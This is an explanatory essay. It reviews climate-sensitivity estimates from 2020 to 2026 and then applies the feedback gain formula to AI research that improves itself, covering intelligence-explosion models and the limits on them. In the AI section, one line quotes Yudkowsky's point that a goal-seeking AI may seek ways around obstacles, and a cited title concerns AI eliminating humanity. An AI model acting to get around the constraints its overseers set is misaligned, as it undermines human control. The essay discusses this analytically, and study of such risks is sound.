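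Uncertainty about aerosols is one reason the upper end is so poorly constrained. The other is the pattern effect, the dependence of feedback strength on where warming occurs. Under the uneven warming of recent decades, the planet has shed heat more easily than it would under the smoother warming that models expect in the long run. Using six model experiments, Sherwood and colleagues estimated this temporary extra heat loss at 0.5 ± 0.3 W/m² per degree. A planet with a true λ of −1.3 would then behave as if λ were −1.8, and its climate sensitivity would appear to be 2.2 °C instead of 3.1 °C.

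For past climates, the team relied mainly on the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. They estimated that the Earth was then 5 ± 1 °C colder than before industrialisation, and that the negative forcing was 8.4 ± 2 watts per square metre. Lower carbon dioxide contributed about 2.3 watts, other greenhouse gases 0.85, larger ice sheets 3.2, sparser vegetation 1.1 and a dustier atmosphere 1.0. (The ice sheets count as a forcing here because climate sensitivity, by convention, leaves them fixed.) If 8.4 watts cooled the planet by 5 °C, the 4 watts from doubled carbon dioxide should warm it by about 2.4 °C. Allowing for the slowness of some responses, and for feedbacks that may have been weaker in a colder climate, moves the best-fitting value to 2.5 °C.

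The ice age provides the strongest evidence against high values because its forcing was large compared with its uncertainty. The net forcing in the historical record could be close to zero, so that record alone can't rule out very high sensitivities. Roe and Armour's estimate of that forcing was only 1.6 standard deviations above zero, whereas the ice-age forcing is more than four standard deviations from zero. With a climate sensitivity of 6 °C, an ice-age forcing of 8.4 watts per square metre would have cooled the planet by nearly 13 °C, but published estimates of the cooling run from about 3 to 7 °C.

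Even so, evidence from the ice age does not rule out a sensitivity of 6 °C. That value could be right if the cooling was near 7 °C and the forcings other than carbon dioxide were less than half as strong as estimated, or if feedbacks were much weaker in the cold. Sherwood and colleagues gave 6 °C about a third of the likelihood of the best-fitting value.

The other past climate they used was a warm period in the Pliocene, 3.3 to 3.0 million years ago, when carbon dioxide was around 375 parts per million. They took the warming to be 3 ± 1 °C, and the best-fitting sensitivity is 3.2 °C. Because the forcing was small, errors in it have a larger effect on the estimate. If carbon dioxide was instead 330 to 350 parts per million, the same warming would imply a sensitivity between about 6.5 and 9 °C.

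### The range of 2020

With all the evidence combined, the median was 3.1 °C, the 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and the 5–95% range was 2.3 to 4.7 °C. Sherwood and colleagues then repeated the calculation with parts of the evidence removed, and with a different prior. Most rows of the table use a prior in which all feedback strengths are equally likely, but the last two use one in which all climate sensitivities up to 20 °C are equally likely.

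| Calculation | Median (°C) | 66% range (°C) | 5–95% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without the historical record | 2.9 | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without the cold periods | 3.2 | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without the Pliocene | 3.1 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without any past climate | 3.3 | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| Without the process evidence | 3.1 | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
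| All evidence, uniform prior on sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| The same, without the process evidence | 3.7 | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

The team regarded four of these tests as plausible alternatives. Three removed the historical record, the cold periods or the Pliocene, and the fourth changed the prior. In all four, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C and the 5–95% range within 2.0 to 5.7 °C. The team judged it too extreme to drop all the process evidence, because that would discard much of what physicists know about the climate.

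The table also shows that the upper bound does not depend on the ice age alone. Removing the evidence from cold periods raises the 95th percentile from 4.7 to 5.1 °C, and removing the Pliocene evidence raises it by the same amount. Removing both raises it to 6.4 °C, so either past climate can largely substitute for the other.

Compared with the IPCC's 2013 range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the narrowing came, in the team's words, "almost entirely from bringing up the low end". The upper end stayed at 4.5 °C under the robustness tests, the same value Charney's panel gave in 1979. The chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C was 7 percent in the main calculation and up to 18 percent in the tests, while the chance of one below 2 °C was under 5 percent in every case. The lower end rose because all three lines of evidence count against low values. A sensitivity of 1.5 °C or less would require clouds to dampen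 warming, aerosols to have barely cooled the planet (or the sea to keep warming unevenly), and geologists to have overestimated temperature changes in both the ice age and the Pliocene.

The gain formula explains the rest of the asymmetry. The range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C corresponds to feedback factors from 0.2 to 0.73, and the range of 2.3 to 4.5 °C to factors from 0.48 to 0.73. The uncertainty in f fell by half, but the temperature range shrank by only about a quarter, because the evidence eliminated low values of f, where a change in f has less effect on warming. Roe and Baker were right that the upper end would be hard to lower, but they were too pessimistic about the range as a whole, largely because they had considered how well a single estimate could constrain the feedbacks.

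### How much depends on independence

Roe and Baker's own model can show what combining estimates achieves. Suppose three studies each estimate f as 0.65 with a spread σ of 0.13. If their errors correlate with one another by an amount ρ, the spread of the average is

σ × √[(1 + 2ρ)/3]

With independent errors ρ is zero and the spread falls to 0.075. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 0.106. If the errors are identical, ρ is 1 and the extra studies add nothing. The gain formula turns these spreads into warming:

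| Estimates of f | Spread of f | 5–95% range (°C) | Chance above 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.13 | 2.1–8.6 | 26% |
| Three, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.106 | 2.3–6.8 | 22% |
| Three, independent errors | 0.075 | 2.5–5.3 | 13% |

Three independent estimates cut the width of the range by more than half, and three correlated ones cut it by about 30 percent. If the correlation between estimates is 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would narrow the range no more than two independent ones.

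Sherwood and colleagues found a range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C, which corresponds to a spread in f of about 0.08, close to the value for three independent estimates. The result therefore depends heavily on the lines of evidence being independent, and they devoted a section of the paper to looking for errors that could affect more than one line.

Some of the shared errors they found would tend to cancel. If aerosols cool the planet less than scientists think, the forcing since the nineteenth century was larger than assumed, so the historical estimate of sensitivity is too high. But ice-age dust would then probably have cooled the planet less too, which would make the ice-age estimate too low. All three lines of evidence also use climate models in some way, which could link their errors. Modellers know how much the planet has warmed and may have discarded models that did not match, in which case the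 process evidence would partly repeat the historical record. To try to avoid this, the team based the strength of each feedback on satellite observations and fine-scale simulations as well as climate models, and did not use the models' own sensitivities.

They identified one error that would make both the historical and the process estimates of climate sensitivity too high. The correction for the pattern effect assumes that the uneven Pacific warming is temporary, caused by natural variation, volcanic eruptions or the slow response of the ocean. If the pattern is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide, the planet has a stabilising feedback that the models lack, and both estimates are too high.

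To test how much this matters, the team assumed that half the variance in the pattern correction came from this source and added the same error to both lines. Using those two lines alone, the 90 percent range widened from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. The effect is modest because their figures imply a correlation of only about 0.18 between the two errors. That correlation depends on the assumption that half the variance is shared, and no calculation can include a shared error that nobody has thought of. The tests that remove a whole line of evidence are cruder but more convincing, because they also remove any error that the line shares with another.

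### The choice of prior

Replacing the uniform prior on feedbacks with a uniform prior on climate sensitivity raised the 95th percentile from 4.7 to 5.7 °C, but the 5th only from 2.3 to 2.4 °C. This moved the upper end more than removing the historical record, the process evidence or the evidence from either one of the past climates did. Only removing the evidence from both past climates moved it further.

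The two priors imply very different starting beliefs, though both sound neutral. If all values of λ are equally likely, a sensitivity above 6 °C is about 0.4 times as likely as one between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, because all the sensitivities above 6 °C fit into a narrow strip of λ near zero. If all sensitivities from 0 to 20 °C are equally likely, a value above 6 °C is nearly five times as likely as one in that range. Relative to the feedback prior, the sensitivity prior favors 6 °C over 3 °C by a factor of four. The evidence against low values is strong enough to overwhelm this difference, but the evidence near the upper end is not.

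David Frame and colleagues argued in 2005 that a uniform prior is the right way to represent ignorance about climate sensitivity. A uniform prior that treats all values from 0 to 20 °C as equally likely gives a 70 percent chance, before any data are considered, that sensitivity exceeds 6 °C. In *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*, Annan and Hargreaves (2011) argued that the uniform prior had unacceptable properties and had produced many of the published estimates that gave a substantial chance of sensitivity above 6 °C. Using assumptions they considered reasonable, they found that the 95 percent limit was easily shown to lie close to 4 °C, and certainly well below 6 °C.

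Sherwood and colleagues raised a different objection to assuming that every sensitivity is equally likely. Sensitivity results from several feedbacks, and the assumption implies that their total tends to be near the edge of instability. The team could arrange this only by assuming that the feedbacks offset one another. In their version, each feedback had a correlation of −0.83 with the sum of the others. New evidence about sea ice would then change a researcher's estimate of the cloud feedback, even without new evidence about clouds.

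This is a good reason to prefer the uniform prior on feedbacks, especially when, as here, the evidence concerns the feedbacks themselves. But that prior is also a choice, and it makes high sensitivities less probable before any evidence is considered. The team kept the other prior among its plausible tests because researchers had not agreed on which to use. The choice of prior alone makes the 95th percentile uncertain by about a degree, which matters to anyone using it to plan for bad outcomes.

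### The IPCC's range in 2021

The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range (at least 90 percent probability) of 2 to 5 °C. Its 2013 report had given no best estimate. The likely range was half as wide as in 2013, and its upper end was below 4.5 °C for the first time. Expressed as a feedback factor, the likely range was 0.52 to 0.70, about a third of its previous width.

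The IPCC's 2021 report drew on the same kinds of evidence as Sherwood and colleagues and reached a similar result, but it used expert judgement to combine the evidence. Its very likely range is slightly wider at both ends, with high confidence in the lower limit of 2 °C but only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5 °C. Roe and Baker's forecast of little change came true in 2013 but would have failed for the 2021 report.

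### A lower estimate

Nic Lewis, an independent British researcher, challenged the 2020 result in *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (2022). He kept the general framework but used a prior calculated from the evidence by a mathematical rule, not chosen by the researcher. He also changed several inputs, citing more recent evidence. His median was 2.16 °C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C and a 5–95% range of 1.55 to 3.2 °C. He concluded that values between 1.5 and 2 °C were quite plausible.

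Most of the difference probably comes from the inputs rather than the prior. In the 2020 tests, switching between two very different priors moved the median by only 0.4 °C, but Lewis's median is nearly 1 °C lower. A sensitivity of 2.16 °C requires λ to be about −1.85 W/m² per degree, some two standard deviations from the combined estimate of 2020, and reaching that value takes a series of revisions in the same direction. Each revision may be defensible, but together they show that a narrow range depends on many judgements about individual numbers, and that the stated ranges do not fully reflect disagreement about those judgements.

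Much of the evidence since 2022 points to higher sensitivity. Newer reconstructions indicate a colder ice age and a warmer Pliocene than earlier ones did, and the latest satellite-based estimate of the cloud feedback, by Wilson Kemsley and colleagues, is higher than the 2020 estimate.

### Higher estimates from Hansen and colleagues

James Hansen, whose NASA group supplied two of the simulations behind the 1979 range, argues that the IPCC's estimate is much too low. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Hansen and Kharecha, 2025) summarises two longer papers, *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023) and *Global warming has accelerated* (2025). Hansen and Kharecha put climate sensitivity at 4.5 ± 1 °C (95 percent range) and claim more than 99 percent confidence that it is substantially above 3 °C.

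The ice age is central to Hansen and Kharecha's case. In the 1980s, the CLIMAP project estimated ice age ocean temperatures from the remains of tiny organisms, assuming that each species lived at the same temperatures as today. It found that the ice age was only 3.6 °C colder than the preindustrial climate. With a forcing of about 6 watts per square metre, this gives a climate sensitivity of 2.4 °C. If the species had partly adapted to the cold, the method would understate the cooling. More recent chemical measurements, which avoid this assumption, give a cooling of 7.0 ± 1.0 °C for the coldest period, and noble gases in ancient groundwater also show strong cooling on land. Hansen and Kharecha derive a sensitivity of 4.8 ± 1.2 °C from this evidence.

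Their result differs from the 2020 estimate for two reasons of about equal size. They use a larger cooling and a smaller forcing. The forcing is smaller because they count only greenhouse gases and the reflectivity of the surface, and leave out the separate forcing from dust. Dividing the cooling by the forcing and multiplying by 4 watts gives:

| Cooling in the ice age | Forcing of 8.4 W/m² | Forcing of 6 W/m² |
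|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 2.4 °C | 3.3 °C |
| 7 °C | 3.3 °C | 4.7 °C |

The larger cooling is well supported. The claim of 99 percent confidence has much weaker support, because it also requires the forcing to be known accurately. A cooling of 7 °C is consistent with a sensitivity of 3 °C if the forcing was 9.3 watts per square metre, well within the 8.4 ± 2 that Sherwood and colleagues gave.

Hansen and Kharecha also use satellite measurements of the Earth's reflectivity. Over about 25 years, the share of sunlight the planet reflects has fallen by about half a percentage point, so it absorbs an extra 1.7 watts per square metre. They attribute 1 to 1.5 watts of this to cloud feedback, while the forcing from greenhouse gases grew by about 1 watt over the same period. In the gain formula, clouds have an effect as large as the original forcing if they add 0.25 to f, on top of 0.5 from water vapour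 and ice. That makes f 0.75 and the climate sensitivity 1.2/(1 − 0.75), or 4.8 °C.

The weak step is the attribution to feedback. Ceppi and colleagues estimate that feedback from low clouds accounts for only 0.09 watts per decade, or about 0.2 watts over 25 years. Their estimate covers only low clouds, so it is not directly comparable with the larger amount attributed to feedback. But when high clouds disappear, the planet also loses more heat, which offsets much of the extra sunlight. Hansen and Kharecha acknowledge that a quantitative analysis has to include this offset.

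Hansen and Kharecha's third argument concerns aerosols. In the IPCC's best estimate, aerosol cooling stayed constant between 1970 and 2005, and the observed warming over that period then fits a sensitivity near 3 °C. If the cooling actually grew by 0.5 watts per square metre, the same warming implies a sensitivity of about 4.5 °C, and if it grew by 1 watt, about 6 °C. This is the trade-off between aerosol cooling and sensitivity that Roe and Bauman had described. The warming since 1970 therefore cannot rule out a high sensitivity, but it supports one only if there is independent evidence that the cooling grew. Hansen and Kharecha cite two aerosol models in which it grew by 0.5 to 1 watt.

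### The pattern effect in past climates

Taken at face value, the newer temperature reconstructions favour higher sensitivity. Recent studies have put Pliocene warming at about 4 °C rather than 3 °C, and one of them inferred a climate sensitivity of 4.8 °C. Another study inferred the same sensitivity from a colder estimate of ice age temperatures. Cooper, Armour and colleagues, in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (2026), accepted the new temperatures but questioned the sensitivity inferred from them. Sherwood and colleagues had corrected the historical record for the pattern effect, but knew too little about where past warming occurred to do the same for past climates.

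The Pliocene had smaller ice sheets, more vegetation in the far north and a different arrangement of land and sea. These changes added forcing in particular regions, and reconstructions show extra warming in the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic. When those waters warm more than the tropics, the lower atmosphere becomes less stable and low clouds decline, which lets in more sunlight. Doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet more evenly, so this effect should be weaker.

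Cooper and colleagues measured the difference with five models of the atmosphere. They ran each model with sea temperatures from the preindustrial climate, a climate with doubled carbon dioxide and several versions of the Pliocene, and kept everything else the same. They then divided the change in energy balance by the warming to get λ for each pattern. All five models amplified warming more under the Pliocene patterns than under the doubled carbon dioxide pattern. The average difference in λ was 0.37 ± 0.32 W/m² per degree, and they used the same average, with an error of 0.23, for the ice age.

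A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. The updated Pliocene forcing of 3.9 watts per square metre and warming of 4.1 °C give a λ of about −0.95 and an implied sensitivity of 4.2 °C. Making λ more negative by 0.37 lowers the implied sensitivity to about 3.0 °C. Applied to Hansen and Kharecha's ice-age figures, the same correction lowers the sensitivity from 4.7 to about 3.3 °C.

Cooper and colleagues reran the 2020 calculation with the new temperatures, the new Pliocene forcing and the pattern corrections. They found a median sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 66 percent range of 2.4 to 3.4 °C and a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C. With a uniform prior on sensitivity, the 90 percent range was 2.3 to 4.6 °C. Changing the prior now moves the 95th percentile by 0.6 °C, compared with 1.0 °C in 2020, as expected with stronger evidence. On a medium emissions path, they estimate warming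 of 2.5 °C above preindustrial levels by the end of the century, with a 66 percent range of 2.1 to 2.9 °C.

The fall in the 95th percentile, from 4.7 °C in 2020 to 4.0 °C, depends on the pattern correction. The correction has the same sign in all five models, but its size is uncertain, partly because the Southern Ocean has few temperature records. The Pliocene and ice-age corrections come from the same atmosphere models and partly the same reconstruction methods, so their errors are correlated, with an estimated coefficient of 0.56. Allowing for this correlation changed the result by less than 0.1 °C, but that figure would not reflect an error common to all the models, for example in how low clouds respond over cold seas. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the West Antarctic ice sheet were lost, the pattern of warming could shift and set off similar amplifying feedbacks.

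The main estimates since 2020 are:

| Estimate | Central value (°C) | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3 | 2.5–4 | 2–5 |
| Lewis, 2022 | 2.2 | 1.75–2.7 | 1.55–3.2 |
| Hansen and Kharecha, 2025 | 4.5 | not given | 3.5–5.5 (95%) |
| Wilson Kemsley and colleagues, 2026 | 3.35 | not given | 2.5–5.0 |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2026 | 2.8 | 2.4–3.4 | 2.1–4.0 |

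The two estimates from 2026 each update a different part of the 2020 calculation. Wilson Kemsley and colleagues changed the cloud feedback and kept the old evidence from past climates, while Cooper and colleagues did the reverse. A rough way to combine them is to treat each line of evidence as a bell curve in λ, remove the old process estimate from Cooper and colleagues' result, and replace it with one that uses the newer cloud feedback. (The same shortcut, applied to the 2020 result, reproduces Wilson Kemsley and colleagues' published median and comes within 0.1 °C of both ends of their range.)

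The combined estimate is about 3.0 °C, with a 66 percent range of 2.6 to 3.7 °C and a 90 percent range of 2.3 to 4.3 °C. The two revisions nearly cancel in their effect on the central estimate, so the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C is unchanged. The chance of more than 4.5 °C falls from 7 percent in 2020 to about 3 percent, assuming the uniform prior on feedbacks and independent errors. Independence is harder to defend here than in 2020, because the low-cloud response to patterns of sea warming now enters all three lines of evidence.

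## The feedback loop in AI research, from Good's 1965 argument to a growth equation

The gain formula holds for any system that feeds part of its response back into its cause, and AI research is becoming such a system. AI systems write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, and this research produces better AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that some version of the loop already operates, since AI companies report that using AI speeds up their research. People were asking whether such a loop could run away long before this.

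### Good's argument and Fermi's pile

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the feedback argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

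The conclusion needs a further premise, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, their total would level off at twice the first, as the total warming does at f = 0.5. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

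The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1985. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the model, in which computing speed initially doubles every two years and AI systems do all the work needed to keep it doubling. After one doubling the AI systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. The model assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of work, but real chip progress has needed more labour and capital each time.

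Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the first nuclear reactor to introduce the problem. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 as a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. Each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out a few inches, k rose, and the neutron level climbed and settled at a higher value. By the gain formula, a pile with a steady trickle of stray neutrons settles at 1/(1 − k) times the level that the trickle alone would maintain, or 100 times at k = 0.99. On the last pull, k reached 1.0006, and the level instead doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

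A feedback loop's strength determines whether it runs away, and the time each cycle takes determines how fast. In the pile, about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. The reaction could not sustain itself without them, so their delay slowed the climb. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

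Yudkowsky wrote that he intended no argument by analogy, and he named one way in which the comparison fails. Uranium bricks do not push the rod back out, but an AI system pursuing a goal may look for a way around an obstacle. He used k to sort existing opinions into three scenarios:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain, so an AI system that works on improving itself soon stops getting anywhere.
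- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI raises the growth rate gradually, perhaps until the economy doubles every few months.
- In an "explosion", k is far above 1. The system rewrites its own software, acquires more hardware and improves very quickly.

Yudkowsky defended the third. One of his arguments was that evolution had not needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence did not seem to become exponentially harder to improve. He also thought nobody understood the design of minds well enough to calculate k in advance, as Fermi had done for the pile.

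### The economists' version

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, wrote Good's argument as an equation. A machine with ability A improves itself at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

If φ is above zero, each gain makes the next one come faster, and ability reaches infinity at a finite date. If φ is below zero, improvement continues but its percentage rate declines. Good's premise that the machine can design a better one is true in both cases, so it does not determine the sign of φ.

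Studies of past innovation suggest that new ideas have become harder to find, which points to a low φ. Aghion and colleagues distinguished two possible reasons. The first is that human researchers have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier of a field, a burden that an AI system might escape if it can absorb far more knowledge. The second is that researchers find the easy ideas first. In that case, they wrote, AI may help with the search but would not change which ideas there are to find.

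They also showed that a runaway does not require AI to do everything. In one of their models, machines do a fixed fraction of research. More machines produce more ideas, and more ideas make the economy richer, so it can buy more machines. The strength of one trip around this loop is the growth in ideas from each unit of growth in machines, multiplied by the growth in machines from each unit of growth in ideas. Growth explodes if this product exceeds 1. A model by Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and co-authors (2026) extends this to a network of inputs that feed one another. There, growth runs away if the network's dominant eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which the network as a whole multiplies a push, exceeds 1.

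These recent models mostly track software efficiency instead of intelligence, which has no agreed scale. Software efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. Ord remarks that runaway growth in software efficiency would strictly be an explosion of labour, since the equations do not describe the researchers becoming more intelligent.

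### The gain formula for research

None of the AI papers discussed here compares the loop with climate sensitivity, so the parallel below is an addition to them. It starts from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let software efficiency A grow at the rate

g = c × E^a × A^(−b)

Here E is research input, meaning all human and AI researchers plus the computing power they use, and c is a constant. The exponent a is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy improvements run out.

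Research input grows for two reasons. Companies hire people and buy chips, which adds growth at a rate n regardless of what AI can do. Better AI adds a further s × g, where g is the growth rate of software efficiency and s is the loop share. Research input therefore grows at n + s × g.

Growth is steady when the extra research exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so that a × (n + s × g) = b × g. Write r for a/b, the returns to research, which is the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research buys. Solving for g gives

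g = r × n / (1 − r × s)

This is the gain formula with f = r × s. Without the loop, efficiency would grow at r × n, the counterpart of the reference warming. That growth adds s × r × n to the growth of research, which adds r × s × r × n to the growth of efficiency, and each further round is f times the one before. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold, r × s = 1, by a similar route. (They call s the "loop gain", which is different from the gain here.)

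If AI does all the research and its labour is the only input, s is 1 and f equals r. Good's premise that machines can take over the design of machines therefore accounts for the value of s, but the explosion also requires r to be above 1, a condition his argument left out.

Suppose r is 1.2 and research input from outside the loop doubles every year. Without the loop, software efficiency would double 1.2 times a year, or once every 10 months.

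| Loop share s | Feedback factor f | Gain | Steady growth (doublings per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 25 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | none | no steady state |

Raising s from 0.3 to 0.6 slightly more than doubles the gain, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 multiplies the gain by seven. Thirty doublings a year would make software a billion times more efficient in twelve months, which nobody expects. The formula stops giving realistic forecasts well before f reaches 1. The same is true for climate, where the formula predicts 30 °C of warming at f = 0.96.

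The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, a fixed push warms the climate by a fixed amount, whereas steady growth in research inputs makes efficiency grow at a steady rate. Efficiency therefore keeps rising without limit even when f is far below 1, and the loop multiplies how fast it rises. Second, the climate's f changes little as the planet warms, but s rises as AI takes over more of the research. Because s was close to zero until recently, a value of f that describes one year may be badly out of date the next.

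### The path over time

The steady rate says nothing about how long growth takes to reach it. Working out how g changes in the original equation gives

dg/dt = g × [a × n − (b − a × s) × g]

The first term in the brackets is the push from outside. The second slows growth, and its effect gets stronger as growth gets faster. A stronger feedback loop weakens this effect, which disappears at f = 1. Above 1, the second term changes sign and speeds growth up.

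The path is easier to follow using the doubling time of efficiency, which is inversely proportional to g. The doubling time moves towards 1 − f times its value without the loop, and the remaining gap shrinks by the same percentage every year. If f is above 1, this target is negative, so the doubling time reaches zero at a finite date and growth becomes infinite. This happens after ln[f/(f − 1)]/(a × n) years if the loop starts at full strength at time zero.

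In the example, a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, which keeps r at 1.2. The loop begins suddenly, when efficiency is doubling every 10 months. The gap then halves every 20 months.

| Loop share s | Doubling time after 2 years (months) | After 5 years (months) | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.4 months |
| 0.6 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 months |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 12 days |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.6 | zero after 6.3 years |

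Below the threshold, growth rises gradually to a plateau, which may be very high. But two years after the start, the doubling time is 4.6 months for a loop that will level off (s = 0.8) and 3.9 months for one that will run away (s = 0.9). The two would be hard to tell apart, much as it is hard to tell one high climate sensitivity from another using the warming record.

High outcomes arrive sooner in this model than in the climate, where the ocean makes the adjustment time grow with the square of the sensitivity. With s = 0.6, growth takes 2.3 years to reach half of its plateau. With s = 0.8, the plateau is seven times as high, but reaching half of it takes 7.6 years, only about three times as long.

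If people stopped adding researchers and chips, n would be zero. Below the threshold, growth would then fade, because the loop can amplify growth from outside effort but cannot sustain it alone. Above the threshold, growth would accelerate anyway, which is why Cunningham and colleagues call the condition "self-sustaining acceleration".

### Why values above 1 stay in the calculation

Roe and Baker could discard values of f at or above 1 because the Earth's climate has been stable. There is no similar reason to discard them for AI research. Nobody has yet run the loop with AI doing most of the work, so the loop's past behaviour is weak evidence of whether it would be stable.

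The history of other technologies points to values of s below 1, but their feedback loops were weaker. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, since better chips power the tools used to design chips. Those tools helped human designers, whereas an AI system could replace them, which would push s much higher.

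At least one loop of this kind seems to have stayed above the threshold for a long time. Ord cites a 1993 study by Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population had risen roughly in proportion to its size. In Kremer's account, more people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people. The equations that fit this pattern give an infinite population at a finite date. The pattern ended in the twentieth century as families chose to have fewer children, which the equations did not include.

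If f can be above 1, the uncertainty has a different shape from the one Roe and Baker studied. Suppose f follows a bell curve, as they assumed. The table gives the chance that it is 1 or more, for three central estimates:

| Feedback spread σ | Mean of f = 0.9 | Mean of f = 1.0 | Mean of f = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 37% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.075 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

With Roe and Baker's figures for the climate, the chance of a runaway was 0.4 percent. Here, at a mean of 0.9, halving the spread from 0.30 to 0.15 still leaves a one-in-four chance. At a mean of 1.0, narrowing the spread doesn't change the chance unless the mean also moves. Even the smallest spread in the table leaves the gain very uncertain. With a mean of 0.9 and a spread of 0.075, the gain is 5.7 at one standard deviation below the mean and 40 at one standard deviation above it.

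There is also less reason to expect a small σ in the first place. The climate's f is a sum of separate feedbacks, but f in the research loop is a product, so the percentage errors in r and s compound. If r and s are each uncertain by 25 percent, f is uncertain by about 35 percent, which is a spread of 0.3 at a mean of 0.9. (A product of uncertain quantities tends towards a lognormal distribution instead of a bell curve. With a median of 0.9 and the same percentage error, this gives a 38 percent chance of f at or above 1, almost the same as in the table.)

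Ord treats a value of f above 1 today as limited evidence for an explosion, because the value may change as AI improves. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the loop behaves at every level of ability up to the highest, and researchers can measure it only over the range they have already seen. He also stresses that behaviour near the threshold is extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI ability are rough.

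### What stops a loop above the threshold

In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek treat infinite output as physically impossible and ask whether growth might for a time resemble a path toward infinite output, until limits such as land or energy bind. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, "Positive feedback does not imply runaway growth." The main things that might stop the loop are scarce hardware, slow experiments, tasks that AI cannot do and physical limits.

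Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models. If experiments and ideas are both essential, extra ideas soon add little without more computing to test them.

Suppose a project takes nine days of thinking, which AI speeds up, and one day of experiments, which it does not. A 1 percent gain in efficiency makes the whole project about 0.9 percent faster, so s is 0.9. With r at 1.2, f is 1.08 and the loop is above the threshold. Once AI is 1.8 times as efficient, the thinking takes five days out of six, s falls to 0.83, f falls to 1, and the runaway phase ends. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times as fast, because the experiments would still take a day.

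The case is deliberately harsh. More efficient software may shorten the experimental work too, because the same chips can then run more experiments, and better researchers may need fewer. As in Yudkowsky's remark about the bricks, a capable researcher who is short of chips will look for methods that use less computing.

More capable AI can also loosen the limit by earning more revenue, which buys more chips and data. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, these economic loops add to the research loop just as separate climate feedbacks add to one another, and growth runs away if the total exceeds 1. With a research loop of 0.8, growth would run away if the economic loops added more than 0.2. They expect those loops to be slower, however, and chip factories and power stations take years to build.

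Growth equations treat the loop as continuous, but each generation of AI takes time to design, train and test. Ord calls this the generation time. He shows that if it cannot fall below some minimum, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. This holds however much each generation improves on the last. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but if each generation also improves on the last by a fixed percentage, growth settles into a fast exponential.

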